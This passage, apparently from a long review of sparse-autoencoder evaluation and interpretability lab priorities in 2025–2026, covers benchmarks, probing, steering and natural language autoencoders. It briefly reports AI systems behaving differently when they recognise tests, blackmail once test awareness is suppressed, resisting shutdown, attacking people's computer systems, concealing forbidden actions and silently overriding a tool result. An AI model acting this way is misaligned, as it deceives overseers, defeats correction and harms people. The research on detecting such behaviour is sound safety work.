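He called sae-probes the most reliable metric he had tested, because it had very little noise and separated SAEs better than any other score except reconstruction. The evidence that it measures the right thing is more indirect, because the artificial test covered sparse probing in general. Scores on that test also reached a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the true quality of those SAEs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. And since probing ignores the decoder, shuffling an SAE's decoder directions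 would not lower its sae-probes score. A researcher who wants to steer or edit a model therefore also needs something like RAVEL.

The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench metrics on which those SAEs had done best.

Chanin was not a neutral party, because he was an author of SAEBench and had worked on the artificial data he used to judge it. But being an author gave him more reason to defend SAEBench's metrics than to reject them, and he released his code. The audit's main limits are that the training tests use one layer of one language model and that real features may not behave like the ones in SynthSAEBench.

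### What authors reported in late 2026

Three papers from the second half of 2026 give an idea of what careful authors had started to include, but not how common it was.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, July 2026) proposed a training loss that penalises an SAE if linear probes trained on its reconstructions make different predictions from probes trained on the real activations. Deshpande used short trial runs and a rule fixed in advance to choose the penalty's weight, then trained three new pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and data, but only one used the new loss. The loss reduced the difference in predictions by 10.6–11.4%, with a confidence interval reported for each pair, and did not worsen reconstruction.

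The paper also reports where the method didn't help. In a pair of SAEs for a Pythia model, probes limited to five latents scored 0.004 lower in AUROC with the new loss, and the abstract mentions the lack of improvement. On the sentences about Mary and John that Makelov had used, GPT-2 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAE spliced in than with the ordinary one. A 2024-style plot of sparsity against reconstruction would not have shown either problem. But all these comparisons are between SAEs, so they can't show whether any SAE was worth using.

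*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026), which Chanin co-authored, followed the audit's advice closely. Its method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It finds which latents should be active through repeated small adjustments, during which latents with similar directions compete to explain the same activation. The team tested BeFOND on the 113 probing tasks, RAVEL and SynthSAEBench, and left out TPP and SCR. They trained BeFOND three times and the main rival SAEs five times.

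With 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND scored 0.789 for accuracy on one-latent probing, against 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The gap of 0.015 is well above Chanin's threshold of 0.004 for that score, but the advantage was smaller with five latents. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748. BeFOND's repeated adjustments take more computing power. Vafaii and colleagues' main comparisons are again only with other sparse methods, and don't include a partly random SAE, principal components or an ordinary probe. The results are therefore good evidence that BeFOND beats earlier SAEs, but they don't show whether it beats simpler tools.

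*TRAIL-UKB*, by Antal, Csutora and other medical researchers in Budapest (November 2026), had the widest range of baselines. It used SAEs to study a small model trained on the diagnosis histories of about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank. The researchers compared the SAEs with random directions, principal components, the model's own activation entries and another kind of learned dictionary. For every unit, they searched for a simple rule that predicts when it is active, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". They then scored the rule on other patients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

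| Units | Variance left unexplained | Median rule score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.2% | 0.699 |
| Another learned dictionary | 7.5% | 0.300 |
| Random directions | 67.2% | 0.220 |
| Principal components | 78.6% | 0.636 |
| Activation entries | 80.9% | 0.751 |

The SAE did far better than random directions on both measures, unlike in some of Korznikov's comparisons, although the baselines here were cruder than his partly trained ones. But simple rules described the raw activation entries even better than they described the latents. Antal and colleagues reported this and based their case for the SAE on its combination of faithful reconstruction and fairly good rules. They also trained the SAEs three times and found that 53% of the latents turned up in at least two runs, so nearly half of any one catalogue of latents might not reappear after retraining.

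They also included a practical task, recognising patients whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression. A classifier based on the SAE had an AUROC of 0.643, against 0.625 for one based on a conventional summary of each patient's history. Its average precision was 0.124, slightly lower than the 0.127 of a classifier using the model's activations directly. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the team said it couldn't establish which method was best.

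Other authors kept using the older scores. In October, five months after the audit, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reported SCR and TPP. It gives SCR scores as different as 0.204 and −0.271 for SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens. A negative score means that switching off the latents for an unwanted concept made the classifier less accurate.

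## How laboratories and academics restated the standard, December 2025 to December 2026

Late in 2025 the argument widened from SAEs to interpretability research as a whole. On 1 December, eight members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now worked on problems it thought people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to go well. It asked other researchers to do the same. The eight included Joshua Engels and Lewis Smith, who had each led a study in which SAEs performed worse than ordinary probes.

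### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

The team's process starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't test it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. For example, if the North Star is to find hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be to give a model a goal and see whether people who haven't been told the goal can discover it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

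Google DeepMind's researchers called this extremely similar to the downstream tasks Marks had been asking for. They added the North Star because they thought a downstream task could show that an insight was true without showing that it mattered.

One of their examples is a MATS project on controlling what a model learns from flawed data. Suppose every training example contains a misleading clue that nobody can realistically remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. The fellows had to stop the model from learning the clue without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they found they could remove the part of the activations corresponding to the unwanted concept during training. SHIFT had worked under a similar but more artificial restriction.

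The team's other main rule, "method minimalism", is that researchers should begin with the simplest and quickest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something new only if those fail. Kantamneni and Engels had started with SAE probes and then looked for baselines that might beat them. Under the new rule, researchers try the baselines first and don't need to train an SAE if one of them solves the problem.

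Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. The test shouldn't depend on interpretability concepts alone. For example, finding a latent that affects the model and seems, from its description, to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence. Showing that a steering vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is better evidence.

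The team considers a comparison with baselines crucial when a paper's contribution is a method, so a paper proposing a new SAE as a tool would need one. When the contribution is an explanation of something a model does, the team considers it enough to derive a nontrivial prediction and check it, so a paper that used an SAE to produce such an explanation might not need the comparison.

### The team's verdict on its SAE research

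In the post, the team reviewed its own work in 2024 and wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and could have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks instead of sparsity-reconstruction curves. The team had taken up SAEs hoping to get an interpretable description of any activation. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned that nothing broke when SAEs were scaled up, and had found designs with lower error, but felt it had learned little about whether that hope was realistic.

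They thought perfect reconstruction was highly unrealistic, but nobody knew how to interpret an error that was lower yet still well above zero. They couldn't say how much error was acceptable for any given use. They also noticed that larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error wasn't just noise.

This judgement benefits from hindsight, and it is hard to know how much sooner the right tests would have settled the matter. Makelov's first comparison in 2024 made SAEs look worse than they were because it used weak ones. If the team had run its harmful-intent test on the SAEs of early 2024, a loss might have shown only that they needed more work. But it would at least have shown the team what to fix, which the error curves didn't.

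The post is more favorable to SAEs as a means of discovery. In another MATS project, fellows studying why models make things up found latents that seemed to fire only on people and things the model knew facts about, or only on those it didn't. Turning these latents up or down could make the model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question. The fellows had not used refusals to find the latents, so the effect on refusals was a real test.

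The authors also mentioned a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though SAEs did worse than the other methods when the data were only in English. Overall, the authors judged SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but thought that a researcher who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it. They remained interested in SAE research aimed at a goal such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

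On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the post, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its open suite of SAEs. The release was consistent with what the company had said in March, that it would cut back on research into improving SAEs but continue to use them. It also let other people keep testing and using SAEs from a major laboratory.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison

In the post's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising a test, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey then subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

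The Google DeepMind team reported that SAEs did not beat the best method, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Such a vector takes almost no work to make. Steering wasn't the main purpose of SAEs, but the team wrote that in 2024 it would have confidently expected them to help suppress abstract concepts of this kind.

AxBench had already found that difference-in-means, a similar method, steered models better than SAEs did, but no practical decision depended on its scores. In the Sonnet case, researchers needed the result to decide how far to trust a model that was about to go on sale. This was a test "in the wild", to use Marks's term, as few of the earlier comparisons had been.

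The case is weak evidence of how far SAEs fell short, because the post gives no score for the SAE features. They may have nearly matched the steering vector or done much worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a page about a talk by Nanda, goes further than the post. Its summary describes simple steering as "more effective than complex methods".

Ranking the methods would also have been difficult. A vector that leads to more misbehaviour isn't necessarily better at removing awareness of the test, because it might contain some concept related to misbehaviour and cause the misbehaviour directly. The Google DeepMind team didn't think this had happened, but called it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team had found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead to blackmail. A benchmark that only counted such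 mentions would have given all these vectors the same score.

### Objections from people who want understanding

One reader replied that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The post does ask for work that produces useful results within about ten years, and it puts extra value on results within two to five.

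The authors had expected this objection and partly accepted it. They thought the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and they disagreed among themselves about how much of it the field needed. But they believed that too many researchers already worked this way because they enjoyed it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. They admitted they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering itself was overcrowded. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the work occupied the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff.

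Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs, is one of the researchers the post names. On 5 December, four days after the post, he defended the goal of full understanding in a reply called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The reply has a forum score of 168, and the original post has 151. Forum scores are a crude measure, but these give no sign that readers had abandoned the older goal.

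Lindsey, whose work on Sonnet was the post's best example, disagreed with part of its advice. He told the authors that objective tasks were useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful during the research. One of his MATS projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the fellows found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as that character. Only then could they ask whether holding it at a high value made the model harder to jailbreak. If they had started by looking for a task, the project might have made no progress.

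The authors agreed that Lindsey's team had been unusually successful. They put this down to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, and didn't think most readers had the same advantages. But this makes the two-week limit practical advice for people without those advantages, and weakens it as a general rule about what counts as good research.

A more basic objection is that researchers may accept a good score in place of understanding. The authors gave the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. Steering Sonnet made a test more informative, but it didn't explain how the model recognised the test. If the next model recognises tests differently, the same kind of vector may fail, and researchers who don't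 know why it worked the first time may not notice.

The team answers that understanding can be tested too. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and members of the team found in an earlier paper that it does. Such tests cover only a narrow range of cases, though. The team's explanation for why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down had passed such a test, but the organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted even when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

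These objections are good reasons to vary the tasks and to examine why a method works. They are a less convincing defence of judging SAEs by reconstruction, because a low reconstruction error doesn't explain how a model recognises a test either.

### From a laboratory's plans to a rule for others

Much of the Google DeepMind post describes what its authors want to work on. A researcher who thinks AGI is fifty years away, or who studies networks out of scientific interest, can reject those priorities without doing worse research. But the authors also proposed a standard for other people's work, though a forum post can't enforce it. They wrote that ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error", which they called perhaps more controversial.

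Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed a standard of this kind for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The twelve researchers, most of them at universities, drew partly on a 2025 ICML workshop. They argue that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for judging them. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards some goal outside interpretability and those decisions "would not have been taken otherwise".

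The standard has two scales for rating work. Concreteness is how exactly researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well they have shown that the action helps. A precise but untested proposal is high on concreteness and low on validation. The examples given of work that is high on both include several model-editing methods, some based on SAEs, so the standard doesn't rule SAEs out.

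The definition doesn't require a method to outperform alternatives. An SAE meets it by leading a developer to remove faulty training data, even if a probe would have revealed the same fault. Under the paper's stricter checklist, a method should outperform standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and not damage the model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench and MIB as recent benchmarks that allow such comparisons.

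They also explain why researchers had little reason to make the comparisons before. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks to get attention. Interpretability papers could be accepted for a novel method alone, while reviewers might dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". At the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The standard did affect how those reviewers judged other people's papers, although authors who submit to such a workshop have agreed to be judged that way.

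Orgad and colleagues don't think every paper must meet the standard. They call exploratory work imperative and cite early studies of circuits, which proposed no particular action but gave later researchers something to build on. Their position allows Gao's kind of research, provided the field as a whole tracks what its findings enable people to do.

### Anthropic's replacement for a list of latents

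Anthropic continued to publish on features and SAEs in 2026. The May *Circuits Updates* included a method that uses features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which features will steer the model's behaviour. Arad and colleagues had tackled the same problem for SAE latents a year earlier. In the June issue, fellows began their write-up of an SAE project by calling SAEs "a valuable tool".

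In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a new method from the company that turns an activation into ordinary prose instead of a list of latents. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the 113-dataset probing study, was one of three lead authors, and Sam Marks was the last author.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, reads an activation x and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, R, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

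loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

This is the first term of the SAE's loss. An SAE has to pass the activation through a short list of active latents, whereas an NLA has to pass it through text. Nothing in the formula requires the text to make sense, so the team first trains both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalises V for drifting too far from its starting point. R doesn't need the later layers of the original model, so for an activation two-thirds of the way through, the two models together have about one and two-thirds times as many layers as the original. An NLA therefore takes far more computing power to run than an SAE.

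NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance after the training on summaries and 60–80% by the end. Two years earlier, Templeton and colleagues had reported at least 65% for their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The figures come from different models and can't be compared directly, but if anything they suggest that the appeal of NLAs isn't better reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says SAEs taught the company a great deal but adds that such tools "don't speak for themselves", so someone still has to work out what each latent means.

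In one set of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained information that the activation ought to hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training, sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The team noted that any language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests were for comparing one NLA with another, not for measuring whether NLAs were more useful than other methods, a distinction that few SAE papers from 2024 had made so clearly.

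The team compared NLAs with other methods on an auditing task, in which an AI agent investigated the model that Marks and others had trained in 2025 to have a hidden goal. Agents with an NLA were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the model's misbehaviour, and could succeed without seeing its training data. This addresses a complaint in the Google DeepMind post that investigators in the original exercise could search training data that included obviously suspicious documents. NLAs therefore beat other methods on a useful task, which SAEs had rarely done, but the result covers only one model.

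NLAs also helped in real investigations, such as finding out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was a native speaker of that language, often well before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the team to suspect, and later find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

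The explanations often get details wrong. An NLA might describe a text as mentioning a particular Korean king when the text is only about his dynasty. The team therefore trusts general themes more than specific claims, gives more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and checks important findings with other methods.

In one case those means included SAEs. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The team confirmed this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how SAE features influence one another and the output. Here SAE features helped to test a hypothesis that came from the NLA, whereas in March 2025 one of Nanda's colleagues had given SAEs the role of suggesting hypotheses.

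### Anthropic's December 2026 priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced a change of direction similar to Google DeepMind's. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also studying how models think at other levels of detail.

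Lindsey's first reasons concern what models had begun to do, not poor results for SAEs. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers who can no longer rely on what a model writes have more need to inspect its activations. Claude and other systems had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to explain why.

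Google DeepMind had also given the new behaviour of recent models as a reason, but it added that it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, and it described SAEs as a case where it had measured the wrong thing. The two laboratories' similar priorities aren't evidence that the SAE benchmarks persuaded both of them, because Lindsey's reasons would make sense even if SAEs had outperformed the alternatives in every comparison.

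Lindsey presents the update as an account of what the Anthropic team is working on and why, so it set no rule for anyone else. It may still influence the field, because Anthropic had done more than any other company to make full decomposition seem achievable. But a researcher elsewhere could keep improving SAEs without contradicting it.

### Ordinary neurons as a rival

SAEs faced a different kind of challenge in autumn 2026 from Goodfire, the company that had trained the SAEs used in AuditBench. Its researchers argued that the original reason for SAEs, the unreadable neuron, was largely a mistake. They meant the units inside a layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately, whose neurons Bricken and colleagues had also studied in 2023. (MIB's "neurons" were plain entries of the activation that passes between layers, so its finding that SAEs did no better than neurons isn't a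 test of Goodfire's claim.)

Nick Cammarata makes the broadest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He had helped find an early example of superposition in an image model, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now thinks he misread it, because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

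Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when he counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He believes that apparently unrelated jobs usually developed from one another. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

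In 2023, a rater for Bricken and colleagues could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in their small model. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the difference from Cammarata's figures, but so may the method of counting. Cammarata says his figures depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Smith and colleagues had similarly complained that SAE latents often seemed meaningless when they fired weakly.

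In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the claim more systematic support. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model was 95% accurate at telling text that made the neuron fire from random text.

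A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the predictions into the running model in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, out of the most that any such prediction could repair. If switching it off raised the loss by 0.012, for instance, and perfect predictions would undo 0.010 of that, the description would undo 0.0073. (These losses are invented.)

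Tom McGrath, who had defended unsupervised learning against Nanda in March 2025, co-wrote the paper, which describes neurons as a way to study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". Neurons are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

But the scores mostly measure whether a description predicts when a unit fires, as autointerp did. Random text is an easy contrast, and Anthropic had already built a harder test with pairs of nearly identical sentences. A neuron could pass all of Goodfire's tests and still not help detect a harmful request or steer a model, so neurons should have to show that they are useful if SAEs do.

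Two Anthropic researchers, one of them a fellow, ran that sort of test within two weeks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions and their effects on the output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations in proportion to how strongly it fires, so it can serve as a detector and supply a steering vector without labels or further training.

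The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also found that comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor discover a model's hidden behaviours.

Neurons did worse than probes at detection, much as SAEs had when labels were available. The result was disappointing for SAEs because each one needs a large training run before anyone can use it. Neurons need no extra training, so they can still be worth trying first even when a probe does better. The rule of starting with the simplest method means that anyone proposing an SAE must now also show that it outperforms neurons.
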